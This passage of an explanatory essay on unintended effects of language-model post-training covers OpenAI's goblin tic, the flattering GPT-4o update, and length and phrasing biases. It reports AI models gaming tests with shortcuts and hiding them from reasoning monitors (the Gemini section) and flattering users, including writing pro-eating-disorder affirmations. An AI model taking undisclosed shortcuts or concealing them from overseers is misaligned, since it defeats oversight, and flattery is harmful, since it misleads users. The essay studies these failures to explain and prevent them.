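If b is 1.1, the word becomes about three times as common everywhere. With invented starting rates, the share of answers mentioning goblins might rise from 3% to 9% for Nerdy and from 0.04% to 0.12% for all others. Nerdy's share of the mentions hardly changes, so the habit can reach every user and still look like a quirk of one personality. If the model had instead learned to use the word only for Nerdy, b would be large with the Nerdy prompt and close to zero without it. OpenAI's measurements are much closer to an equal increase everywhere.

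The Nerdy reward favoured mentions of goblins in one setting and neither rewarded nor penalised them in others. The same weights produce the answers in every setting, so nothing in the reward would have kept the habit confined to one. Beam's needless follow-up questions spread in a similar way, from tasks that required questions to ordinary conversations.

OpenAI infers this transfer from the parallel rise and says only that the evidence "suggests" it. Another reward that applied to all conversations and slightly favoured whimsical metaphors could also have raised both rates. OpenAI doesn't report a direct test, which would mean training two copies of the same checkpoint, one with the Nerdy reward and one without, and comparing how often they mention goblins in answers to ordinary prompts. Transfer is still the more likely explanation, because the audit had already singled out the Nerdy reward.

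### How rollouts carried goblins into the next model

The habit had a second way to spread, because OpenAI uses some of its models' rollouts as SFT examples. In the loop the company describes, training rewards a playful style, and some of the rewarded answers mention goblins. The model then mentions goblins more often in its rollouts, and some of these rollouts become SFT data, which makes the model even more likely to mention goblins.

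OpenAI searched the SFT data for GPT-5.5 and found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". It later identified "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon" as verbal tics too, but found that most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

SFT alone would not make the habit grow, because it copies the proportions in its data. If 1% of the rollouts contain goblins and the developer picks examples at random, the next model will also use goblins about 1% of the time, however often the loop repeats. Growth requires selection. Suppose a rollout with a goblin is twice as likely as any other to be good enough, by the reward's standard, to enter the SFT data. The odds of a goblin then double each time:

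| Rounds of selection and SFT | Answers with goblins |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% |
| 1 | 2.0% |
| 2 | 3.9% |
| 3 | 7.5% |

These invented numbers show the two parts of the loop separately. The reward makes goblins more common, and SFT passes the increase on, even to a model that never trains on the Nerdy reward. If a developer collected answers written under the Nerdy prompt and left the prompt out of the SFT examples, the next model would learn to write that way for everyone. OpenAI doesn't say whether it did this.

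OpenAI's search found the words in the SFT data, but it doesn't show that rewarded rollouts had put them there, or how much of GPT-5.5's habit came from those examples. The swapping experiments on Gemini make it plausible that the examples contributed, since they showed that a model can pick up a teacher's odd traits through SFT on the teacher's answers. OpenAI could run a similar experiment by having a model without the habit rewrite the creature examples and then training GPT-5.5's base model on the new set.

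GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4, even though it never had a Nerdy personality. The Nerdy system prompt therefore can't have directly caused the habit, which the model must have learned in training. The SFT data could have been the source. The Nerdy reward could also have produced the habit, but OpenAI doesn't say whether GPT-5.5's own reinforcement learning still included it.

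### The repairs

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, shortly after it launched GPT-5.4. Goblin mentions should then have fallen by about two-thirds if former Nerdy users saw them at the same rate as everyone else. OpenAI did see a drop in GPT-5.4 Thinking. The company also removed the reward that favoured goblins and filtered out training examples that contained creature words.

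These last two changes came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before OpenAI found the cause. Employees noticed the goblins immediately when they tested the model in Codex, so OpenAI added an instruction to the prompt that Codex gives the model. The instruction, printed in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, bars the model from talking about the six creatures from the tic, which it lists by name, or any "other animals or creatures" unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's request.

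Readers found the ban in the code for Codex, which OpenAI had posted on GitHub, a site for sharing software. The ban appeared twice in more than 3,500 words of instructions, according to an Ars Technica report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Codex System Prompt Includes Explicit Directive To 'Never Talk About Goblins'*. OpenAI published its explanation later the same week, Gizmodo reported in *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*.

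The explanation includes a command that starts Codex without the ban, for users who want to "let the creatures run free". When GPT-5.5 leaves goblins out of its code comments in Codex, it is therefore following an instruction, and it still has the habit of mentioning them as a side effect of its training. OpenAI knew about the habit by the time it released GPT-5.5, so it had also chosen to tolerate it.

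Some readers thought the repair was superficial. One argued that the deeper problem was a reinforcement learning pipeline that OpenAI poorly understood, and that a superintelligent AI would not let its developers reverse a mistake like this. Another replied that OpenAI might still draw that lesson later, with the goblins as part of the evidence. OpenAI was more positive in its own account, reporting that the investigation gave its researchers new tools for auditing a model's behaviour and fixing problems at their source.

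The criticism is fair for the instruction in Codex, which OpenAI presents as a way to mitigate the habit. It is less fair for the removal of the reward, which addresses the best-supported cause. It is partly fair for the data filter. Deleting the goblin examples might fail, as deleting the date-related ones did for Gemini, if the remaining answers are whimsical enough for the model to reconstruct the habit. Rewriting the examples without the creatures would be safer and would keep whatever else they teach.

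OpenAI's figures stop at GPT-5.5, so they can't show whether the changes to training worked. A test would need a model trained entirely after those changes, with any ban on goblins removed from its prompt. If a ban stayed in, a model that had lost the habit would look the same as one that was following the instruction. Counting other words could also show whether a different tic had replaced the goblins.

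### Google's misplaced penalty

Google made a mistake that affected a model's written reasoning, which is more serious than affecting its word choice. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to that reasoning. A shortcut is a way to get the reward without doing the task properly, such as writing code that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem.

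Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in Cheng's forum posts, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026), describes the run, which was small and not part of any production model. During the run, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

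If the signs of shortcuts are a good guide to their number, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start there were 126 at the end:

| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Shortcuts not mentioned | 11 | 46 |
| Total | 100 | 126 |

Shortcuts that the reasoning didn't mention roughly quadrupled. Anyone who searched the reasoning only for suspicious words would have concluded that training had removed more than half of the problem.

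Some invented scores show how a penalty can do this. Suppose an honest attempt passes the tests 60% of the time, a shortcut always passes, passing earns 1 point, and a shortcut that the grader notices costs 1 point. If the model mentions the shortcut in its reasoning, the grader notices 90% of the time. If it doesn't, the grader has only the code to go on and notices 20% of the time. The average scores are

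honest attempt: 0.6

shortcut, mentioned: 1 − 0.9 = 0.1

shortcut, not mentioned: 1 − 0.2 = 0.8

Training would then favour unmentioned shortcuts over both honest work and mentioned shortcuts. If the grader couldn't read the reasoning, both kinds of shortcut would score 0.8. The model would still learn to take shortcuts, but training wouldn't discourage it from mentioning them.

Google compared this run with a similar one in which the grader could no longer see the model's reasoning. OpenAI reported no such comparison for the goblins. In Google's comparison run, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start, which is good evidence that the misplaced penalty caused the drop in mentions. The comparison doesn't show that the penalty caused the 26% rise in shortcuts, which ordinary reinforcement learning might have produced anyway.

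In both companies' cases, training also changed something the developer hadn't specified. OpenAI wanted a playful style, and goblins started turning up in its models' answers. Training meant to make Google's model take fewer shortcuts led it to mention them less. Users could see the goblins, and OpenAI found their cause by counting words. Counting words would have misled Google, because its side effect was that mentions of shortcuts disappeared. Google cites the run as one example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

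Keeping a model's reasoning away from the grader may not stop training from changing it. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, a research note, describes small experiments that penalised models for admitting in their final answers that they had cheated. The models also stopped mentioning the cheating in their reasoning, or chain of thought (CoT), although the penalty applied only to the answers. As with the goblins, the training signal affected behaviour outside the setting where the developers applied it.

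Other companies have made a mistake like Google's. *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation independent of OpenAI, reports that graders could read the models' reasoning during some of the training of recent OpenAI models, and that Anthropic has had similar accidents. OpenAI studied the consequences and presented evidence that its models' reasoning had not become harder to monitor. The reviewer mostly agreed with the analysis. A grader that can read the reasoning doesn't necessarily penalise anything in it, so the damage probably depends on what the grader is scoring. Google's grader was checking for shortcuts, which the model had been disclosing in its reasoning.

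## The flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model that ran ChatGPT at the time. It had trained the new version partly on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give ChatGPT's answers. The resulting model flattered people. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, a thread on OpenAI's forum, one user complained that it called people brilliant, visionary and sometimes even divine. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* retells a more worrying case from Bloomberg, in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and ChatGPT wrote them. OpenAI started to withdraw the update on 28 April.

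Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy, which *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) defines as seeking human approval in unwanted ways. It includes unearned praise, agreeing with a user's false claim, and dropping a correct answer when the user objects.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published within days of the update, said that the company had adjusted the default personality to make it feel "more intuitive and effective" and had relied too much on short-term feedback. A follow-up, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, gave more detail about the training on 2 May 2025.

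OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024, each with new post-training. Staff often test many small changes separately and then combine them in one model. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that each may have contributed to the flattery when combined.

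One of the changes added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI already used rewards for qualities such as correctness, safety and agreement with its Model Spec. It believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check".

Some invented numbers show how this could happen. Suppose the model flatters the user in 20% of its answers after SFT. The primary reward is 0.2 lower for flattering answers than for other answers, and the reward from users' ratings is 0.4 higher. The total reward is a weighted average of the two, and training reaches the optimum given by the exponential formula with β = 0.1.

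| Weight of users' ratings | Total reward for flattery | Flattering answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.20 | 3% |
| 20% | −0.08 | 10% |
| 40% | +0.04 | 27% |

When the ratings have a weight of 20%, the total reward still discourages flattery, but the model flatters three times as often as it would without them. A developer could therefore check that the total reward is higher for honest answers and still release a noticeably more flattering model.

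OpenAI has not published the real weights, and its accounts include no results from a version trained with all the other changes but without the ratings, which would show how much the ratings mattered. OpenAI says only that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. It also says that memory made the flattery worse in some cases, but that it has no evidence of a general effect.

### What the tests showed

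OpenAI tested the update in three main ways before releasing it to everyone. One was offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of prompts about mathematics, coding, personality and other topics. The results generally looked good. None of the tests OpenAI required for a release measured sycophancy, although some of its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance.

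OpenAI also gave the new version to a small number of users and compared it with the old one on ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. These users seemed to like it. The expert testers, who talk to each new model before release, were less happy. Some said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, though according to OpenAI they were more concerned about tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy.

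A New York Times investigation, republished in Khaleej Times as *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It reports that engineers made many candidate versions of the update and tested the handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety on users. Four employees told the newspaper that users preferred the answers from the most successful version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. varunprajan's *Turning a big dial and constantly looking back at the audience* quotes another passage from the investigation, in which a member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, recalls that the team thought HH felt off. According to Slashdot's summary, *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality*, the Times found that OpenAI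 overruled the team because the trials showed users kept coming back.

OpenAI's own explanation is similar. It chose to launch because of the positive signals from users, and later called this "the wrong call".

The user trial was a poor safeguard against flattery. OpenAI had trained the model to earn good ratings from users, then judged it partly by whether users rated it well. A model that had learned to please users with flattery would do well in both the training and the trial. Picking the most popular of several versions selects for flattery again, if flattery helps make a version popular.

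The release reached all users on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from complaints and internal data that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night the company changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Like the later ban on goblins in Codex, the new prompt did not remove the underlying tendency, which remained until OpenAI replaced the model.

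OpenAI then promised to add tests for sycophancy, treat problems with a model's personality as grounds for blocking a release, and give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

### How a mild preference becomes flattery

Sharma and colleagues had published evidence for the likely mechanism in 2023. They took 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public set of human preference data from Anthropic, and had GPT-4 compare the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. They fitted a statistical model to predict which answer people had preferred. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. People also preferred truthful answers, other things being equal.

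No single feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. But training can turn even a 56 to 44 preference into a strong habit, as with the confident tomato answers.

Real reward models score agreement above correction on only some questions. Shapira and colleagues took questions in which the user states a false belief and, for each, generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of the questions. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of answers grew, agreement became more common on the questions where it had scored higher and less common on the others. This may explain why Sharma and colleagues found that stronger optimisation against the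 reward model for Claude 2 increased some kinds of sycophancy and reduced others.

Shapira and colleagues also conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt rates the answers, because that person may share the mistake in it. This applies to the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, which let users rate answers to their own prompts. A user who believes something false may therefore give a thumbs-down to an answer that corrects it.

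*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study at Meta, provides some support. It measured how much more often raters preferred the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one. The gap was 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on models' answers, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which has raters from five countries. Much of this was harmless, because agreement is appropriate when the user is right. But for moral or interpersonal claims that were wrong, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. The datasets also differ in their topics and instructions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of who does the rating.

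An assistant can also learn to agree more often without any human raters. OpenAI wrote that it had designed ChatGPT's default personality to be useful, supportive and respectful, and that such qualities can have unintended side effects. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested this idea by asking Claude Opus to write grading instructions for 20 values, including supportiveness. They had chosen values likely to cause sycophancy but didn't mention it in their request. The instructions for supportiveness penalised answers that "challenge the user's position". The team then trained copies of a small Llama model with an AI judge that followed either these instructions or ones that favoured the opposite value. Copies trained with the original instructions agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test answers, compared with 36.9% for those trained with the opposite ones. The largest difference, 6 points, was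 for supportiveness.

Shapira and colleagues derive a correction that would stop preference training from making sycophancy more common. It subtracts a penalty λ from the reward whenever an answer endorses a user's false claim. If all agreeing answers get one score and all correcting answers get another, λ is the difference between the two scores, and the model agrees as often as it did before training. The developer would need a reliable way to detect agreement, and the team has not tested how well the correction preserves the other benefits of training.

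### Sycophancy before and after preference training

If preference training were the main source of sycophancy, models should be much less sycophantic just before it. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested this on three open models with a public checkpoint from each training stage. In one test, correct answers to mathematical and medical questions were met with increasingly forceful objections. In another, users stated their opinions and asked the model to pick a side. The third, on personal advice, measured whether the model validated users' feelings, avoided direct guidance or accepted their framing of a problem. Each cell gives three sycophancy scores, in per cent: for the base model, after SFT and after preference training.

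| Model | Objections to correct answers | Users' opinions | Personal advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 66, 53, 48 | 71, 92, 92 | 41, 77, 74 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 78, 61, 64 | 72, 80, 82 | 53, 84, 88 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 59, 51, 45 | 72, 85, 92 | 48, 75, 74 |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. SFT had a much larger effect on the tests of opinions and advice. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that other AI models that had already been through preference training wrote many of the SFT answers. This complicates the result, because a liking for agreement among one company's raters could reach another company's model through SFT.

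Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, got a very different result for the same Olmo model. They asked 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study answered correctly, then objected with lines such as "Are you sure?" Olmo gave in 12% of the time after SFT and 32% after DPO, while the official Tülu 3 became slightly less likely to give in after DPO. The milder objections may explain part of the difference from Yang's result, since Yang's SFT version of Olmo already gave in about 60% of the time.

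In nearly half of Olmo's DPO pairs, the preferred answer came from a large Qwen model and the rejected one from a small Qwen model. The large model gave in to objections 22.5 times as often as the small one, and Olmo seems to have picked up this difference from answers about other things. A preference for agreement did not cause Olmo's increase, since preferred answers were no more agreeable than rejected ones. When only one answer in a pair accepted a user's false premise, it was the preferred answer just 10.6% of the time. After training on the Qwen pairs alone, Olmo gave in 35% of the time, compared with 0.6% when the preferred and rejected answers were swapped. Removing the 60,000 pairs that seemed most responsible did not help, much as deleting examples had failed to remove Gemini's odd traits.

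Whether base models are already sycophantic depends on which behavior researchers count as sycophancy. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) found in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* that a claim in the prompt influenced every base model they tested, and had more influence if it came from a professor than from an unreliable stranger. Yet the base models mostly kept an answer they had already given when the user only expressed doubt. All the post-trained models changed their answers more often than their base models did, including those that had only been through SFT.

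Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, followed 741 checkpoints from 30 open models and found that most yielded to users before post-training began. They inserted a moral verdict into the conversation as if the model had given it, whereas Yao's models defended their own answers. This may be why the base models in the two studies behaved differently. In Olmo 3, yielding rose sharply during midtraining, when the developer added data that included instructions. Post-training could then raise or lower it, typically by 11 percentage points.

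None of these studies trained a model on thumbs-up ratings, so they don't refute OpenAI's explanation. They do show that this explanation can't account for sycophancy in general. The version of GPT-4o that OpenAI restored had also been through preference training, and it flattered people less. An explanation of the April 2025 episode has to account for the difference between the two versions, and a new reward that favoured agreement is a plausible cause.

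### Was the flattery meant to keep people engaged?

The forum user who objected to being told such things called the flattery "manipulation". OpenAI said it was unintended. If OpenAI had wanted flattery to keep people using ChatGPT, we would expect to find a reward or instruction designed to produce it, and staff who noticed it in testing and were satisfied. If it was a mistake, we would expect to find rules against flattery, a gap in the tests and a quick reversal.

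Much of the record is consistent with the flattery being a mistake. The Model Spec explicitly discouraged sycophancy, OpenAI had no release test for it, and the published accounts don't mention any reward or instruction intended to produce flattery. The quick withdrawal is weaker evidence than it looks, because a company that cared only about usage might also withdraw a model that its most vocal users hated.

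But OpenAI was also trying to get people to come back. According to The Decoder, which summarised the Times investigation, daily and weekly return rates had become key measures of success under Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT. OpenAI chose to include users' ratings in the reward, and it released the update because the user trials went well. It had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", and Sharma and colleagues had published their results 18 months earlier.

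OpenAI most likely optimised for users' approval on purpose and got flattery as a side effect, one that was easier to foresee than the goblins. Rewarding approval can produce flattery even if the company doesn't want it, so evidence that OpenAI cared about engagement doesn't show that it designed the flattery. The release wasn't necessarily an accident, though, even if OpenAI didn't intend the flattery.

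Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, while The Decoder reports that the Model Behavior team found HH too "sycophantic". If The Decoder is right, OpenAI knowingly tolerated the side effect, whereas by OpenAI's own account it overrode a vaguer concern. A court may hear more about this, because the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, have sued OpenAI. Digitalic's *Sycophancy* (2026) reports that the case will bring the sycophancy of chatbots before a jury.

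### How more recent assistants score

In October 2026, Bhattacharjee and colleagues published results for 14 assistants on 3,298 messages written to elicit undue agreement. A model failed if it did not challenge a claim that called for correction, so agreeing with a user who was right did not count as a failure. Failure rates ranged from 0.18% to 47.88%, with some Claude models close to zero. The newest models in the test, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 4.6 Opus, are no longer their developers' latest. An AI graded the responses and agreed with people's judgements on about 92% of a sample, so small differences between the best models may not mean much.

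The assistants agreed more with users who seemed closed to disagreement. They failed on an average of 34.2% of those users' messages, compared with 14.0% of messages from users who seemed open to it.

The study also tested a setup similar to ChatGPT's memory, one of the features OpenAI had changed in the April update. When the researchers put a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message, all 14 assistants became more likely to agree inappropriately, by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different person had little effect. An assistant that remembers its user may therefore be more sycophantic than its score on a test without user profiles suggests.

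## Long answers, stock phrases and sameness

Raters also reward habits other than flattery, often without noticing. A gardener who asks whether it is bad to water tomatoes at noon may get 400 words under bold headings, a stock phrase like "This isn't just watering. It's timing", and much the same advice as every other gardener who asked. Most of the evidence traces these habits to post-training, but the evidence is much stronger for length than for stock phrases.

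### Why long, formatted answers win

In datasets of human comparisons, the longer of two answers wins more often than chance. Singhal and colleagues documented this in 2024, and *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites the result alongside later findings. Some of the preference is sensible, because a complete answer often needs more words. But a reward model learns only from which answer won, and length is easier to learn than completeness. Reward models can learn to favour formatting in the same way. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) counts the characters that produce paragraphs, bold text and exclamation marks (as in "Sure!") to test whether reward models favour them.

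A preference too weak for raters to notice can lengthen answers a lot. Say that answers average 300 words after SFT, with a standard deviation of 100 words and a bell-shaped spread. Raters choose an answer that is 100 words longer than its rival 52.5% of the time. On the Bradley-Terry scale this is a reward gap of 0.1, or 0.001 per word. The exponential formula then moves the average length by

shift = reward per word · (standard deviation)² / β

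With β = 0.1, the shift is 0.001 · 10,000 / 0.1 = 100 words, so the average answer becomes a third longer.

Reward models' preferences can also differ from people's. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) changed one superficial feature of an answer at a time and compared people's choices with those of preference models, which judge answers as reward models do. Across all the features, the models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of evaluations. The paper traced the biases to the training data of widely used reward models.

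People don't always prefer the longer answer. *BiasReducer* (2026) builds a test from a public collection of about 140,000 human preferences, using pairs in which the person chose the shorter answer even though the other was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much formatting. A reward model that relies on length will get these pairs wrong.

Replacing the raters with AI graders doesn't solve the problem. Many developers now have a model grade answers against a rubric, a checklist of things a good answer should do. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a study by Mahmoud and colleagues in which 90.2% of the rubric weight went to items that require something to be present, such as a mention of evaporation in the tomato answer. Longer answers to the same prompt satisfied more of these items but did no better on items that require something to be absent, such as an invented fact. The checklist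 therefore rewards the model for including more, even if the grader has no bias toward length.

AI judges can also learn to favor longer text during their own training. In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) had models from each stage of two open training pipelines choose between short stories. The stories' length and order influenced the post-trained judges more than they influenced the base models.

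Length is one of many features that tend to accompany good answers without making them good. Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, planted such features in training data. In one dataset, most of the correct answers contained an irrelevant date and none of the wrong answers did. The team trained Llama models of three sizes on this and similar datasets, using SFT, DPO or KTO, another preference method. Raising the share of examples with the planted feature from 10% to 90% often, but not always, lowered accuracy. SFT generally held up better on questions about a document, and the preference methods held up better on arithmetic. The team measured accuracy but not how often the models added needless dates, so the results show more directly that a misleading feature can lower accuracy than that models learn to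 copy it.

A long answer can be specified behaviour, since some developers want thorough answers and these can be requested in a system prompt. The extra length that serves neither the developer nor the user is the side effect, and it is hard to measure because the right length depends on the question.

### What happens when developers correct for length

Developers can balance the preference data so that long and short answers win equally often. They can also give the reward model two outputs, then discard the one that captures the effect of length. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Bu et al., 2025) found that both methods weakened the link between length and reward. But the corrected reward models agreed with people less often overall, and their failure rate more than doubled on prompts where people wanted the longer answer.

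*One Bias After Another* (2026) reports a similar problem in current reward models. The researchers used school mathematics questions because a correct answer to one can be very short or very long. They had a model pad the correct answers to an average of 477 words and checked whether this changed the reward models' choices. An older reward model based on DeBERTa favoured the padded answers, while some state-of-the-art ones penalised them. A developer who tests only for a preference for long answers would miss a bias against them.

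Correcting length can also make another bias worse. *Reward Bias Substitution* argues that optimisation shifts to whatever other superficial features the reward model still favours, most likely sycophancy and expressed confidence. The tomato answers show one way this could happen. Half of them are long. Of the long answers, 20% are confident, compared with 60% of the short ones, so 40% are confident overall. If a length penalty cuts the share of long answers from 50% to 20%, the confident share rises to 52%, although the reward for confidence hasn't changed.

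*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* proposes the more targeted correction of adding preference pairs in which the answer with the unwanted feature is rejected. If the two answers are otherwise alike, the reward model has to learn to penalize the feature itself. Adding pairs is safer than removing them for the same reason that replacing Gemini's answers worked better than deleting them. The developer still has to know which features to look for.

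### "This is not X. It is Y."

Many readers now take it as a sign of AI writing when a writer denies a modest description and replaces it with a grander one, as in "This is not a course. It is a journey of transformation." Boggia (2026), in *Artificial Epanorthosis*, identifies this as a rhetorical figure that Cicero used and counts its uses per 10,000 words in texts by three Claude models and by people.

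| Genre | People | Claude models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeches | 14.9 | 33.5 | 2.2 |
| Academic abstracts | 3.6 | 7.8 | 2.2 |
| Argumentative essays | 17.2 | 22.0 | 1.3 |
| Encyclopedia articles | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| Journalism | 2.4 | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| Fiction | 7.5 | 4.1 | 0.5 |
| Informal questions and answers | 8.2 | 1.3 | 0.2 |

The models overused the figure in speeches and underused it in informal answers, where people often correct themselves. Only these two differences were statistically significant, and neither would remain so after a strict correction for running seven tests. The human speeches were also old, and included some by Jefferson and Lincoln.

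The counting program's errors are a bigger problem. When Boggia and a colleague checked an Italian version by hand, 82% of its hits in model writing were real examples of the figure, compared with 17% in human writing, where "not … but" usually marks an ordinary contrast. Nobody checked the English version. If it makes the same errors, the human rates in the table are far too high. Correcting them would raise the ratio for speeches from 2.2 to about 11 and the ratio for informal answers from 0.2 to about 0.8, so the apparent underuse there would almost disappear. This calculation is rough because it ignores the examples the program missed and the check covered only 26 passages of model writing.

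A much larger study did find heavy overuse. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) describes this industry study, in which Druck and colleagues compared 10,000 web articles from before ChatGPT with 90,000 articles that nine recent models wrote on matched topics. GPT-6 Astra used "corrective framing" about 12 times as often as people did. This category is broader than Boggia's and includes phrases such as "rather than" and "does not".

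Models' frequent use of "not X but Y" doesn't make every use a fault. "A tomato is not a vegetable but a fruit" corrects something that many readers believe, whereas saying that a course is not only a course corrects a belief nobody held. *Not X, but When* (2026), which studies the Mandarin version of the pattern, therefore examines both how often models write such corrections and whether the context calls for them.

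Boggia blames the habit on promotional writing in the pretraining data and, above all, on RLHF, because raters tend to like answers that sound confident and emphatic. This is plausible but untested, since the study included no base models, and the support for it comes from research on other features. Juzek and Ward investigated why models overuse words such as "delve" and found no evidence that the raw training data was responsible. Their tests were consistent with RLHF playing a part but didn't settle the question. Reinhart and colleagues found that the grammar and rhetoric of instruction-tuned models differ more from human writing than those of base models do. This suggests that post-training plays a role, but it doesn't separate the effects of SFT from those of RLHF. Anyone could investigate further by counting how often the figure of speech appears in the output of each of Olmo's public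 checkpoints, much as OpenAI counted mentions of goblins during training.

Boggia found ways to reduce it. In Italian, adding one line to the prompt that told the Claude models to write affirmatively cut the rate by 72% in speeches and 70% in argumentative essays. Boggia also trained an open Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, using SFT on 797 plainly worded answers. This reduced the rate from 75.4 to 1.7 per 10,000 words, well below the Italian human rates of about 12 to 14. The training had changed only a small add-on to the model's weights, so Boggia could reduce the add-on's effect. At three-quarters strength, the rate in argumentative essays was 12.3 per 10,000 words, about the same as the human rate.

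An earlier attempt with DPO had failed. After training on 570 pairs of emphatic and plain answers, the model ranked those pairs correctly but used the figure slightly more often in new texts, where the rate rose from 60.3 to 68.9. A model can lower the DPO loss by shifting the odds between the two versions of an answer without changing its most likely response to a new prompt. The success of SFT doesn't show that SFT caused the habit, because training a model to imitate plain answers can suppress a habit that arose at any stage of training.

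### Why AI prose can be hard to read

Some assistant prose is difficult because each sentence packs in too much. In *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) looked for features that psychologists have linked to slow or difficult reading. These include nouns turned into verbs ("calendar it"), stacks of three or more nouns, unusual word pairs, and inanimate things doing what people or animals normally do (a problem "bites"). They also counted relative clauses that omit "that" ("the book the professor wrote").

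The team collected casual conversations, coding sessions and essays from 14 models. To test whether a model could have said the same thing more simply, they used software to translate each sentence into Japanese and back. If a feature became rarer in the translated text, the model could have used a more ordinary wording.

Machine translation made most of the features rarer in most of the newer models' texts, but it changed little in those of the two Llama models and the Olmo base model. This difference suggests that the newer models' wording was less ordinary. The drop alone would be weak evidence, because machine translation tends to flatten any writer's style. All nine of the frontier and near-frontier models also used more unusual word pairs than people did, and more inanimate subjects with verbs meant for living things. These comparisons with people use the essays, and the people were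 American school pupils. The team didn't test whether readers struggled with the AI texts.

Clark and colleagues attribute the density to how newer models are trained. Reinforcement learning on mathematics and code rewards a correct result, whether or not a person could follow the explanation. If the model also has to save tokens, it may learn to compress its language. Olmo fits this account, since the unusual wording increased from the base model to the Instruct version and again to the Think version, which reasons before it answers. But *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) reports that the two versions also differ in their training data, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning.

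To test the mechanism directly, Clark and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to turn lists of facts into sentences. A program checked that each sentence was correct, and the reward fell by λ for every token. The model could write "knew that the answer was wrong" or leave out "that" and save a token. The exponential formula predicts how the penalty changes the odds of the shorter version:

new odds = old odds · exp(λ · tokens saved / β)

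With β = 0.04 and one token saved, a penalty of 0.01 multiplies the odds of the shorter version by about 1.3, and a penalty of 0.1 multiplies them by about 12. In the experiment, the shorter version did become more common as the penalty rose. Without the KL term (β = 0) to limit the change, even the smallest penalty led the model to omit "that" more than 98% of the time in the two constructions it was trained on, whereas people keep or omit it depending on the context.

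In the runs with no length penalty, the model was rewarded only for correctness. Without the KL term, it ended up using the shorter version anywhere from 0% to 100% of the time, depending on the random seed. Training for correctness removed the pressure to write as people do, but only the length penalty pushed the model towards dense writing.

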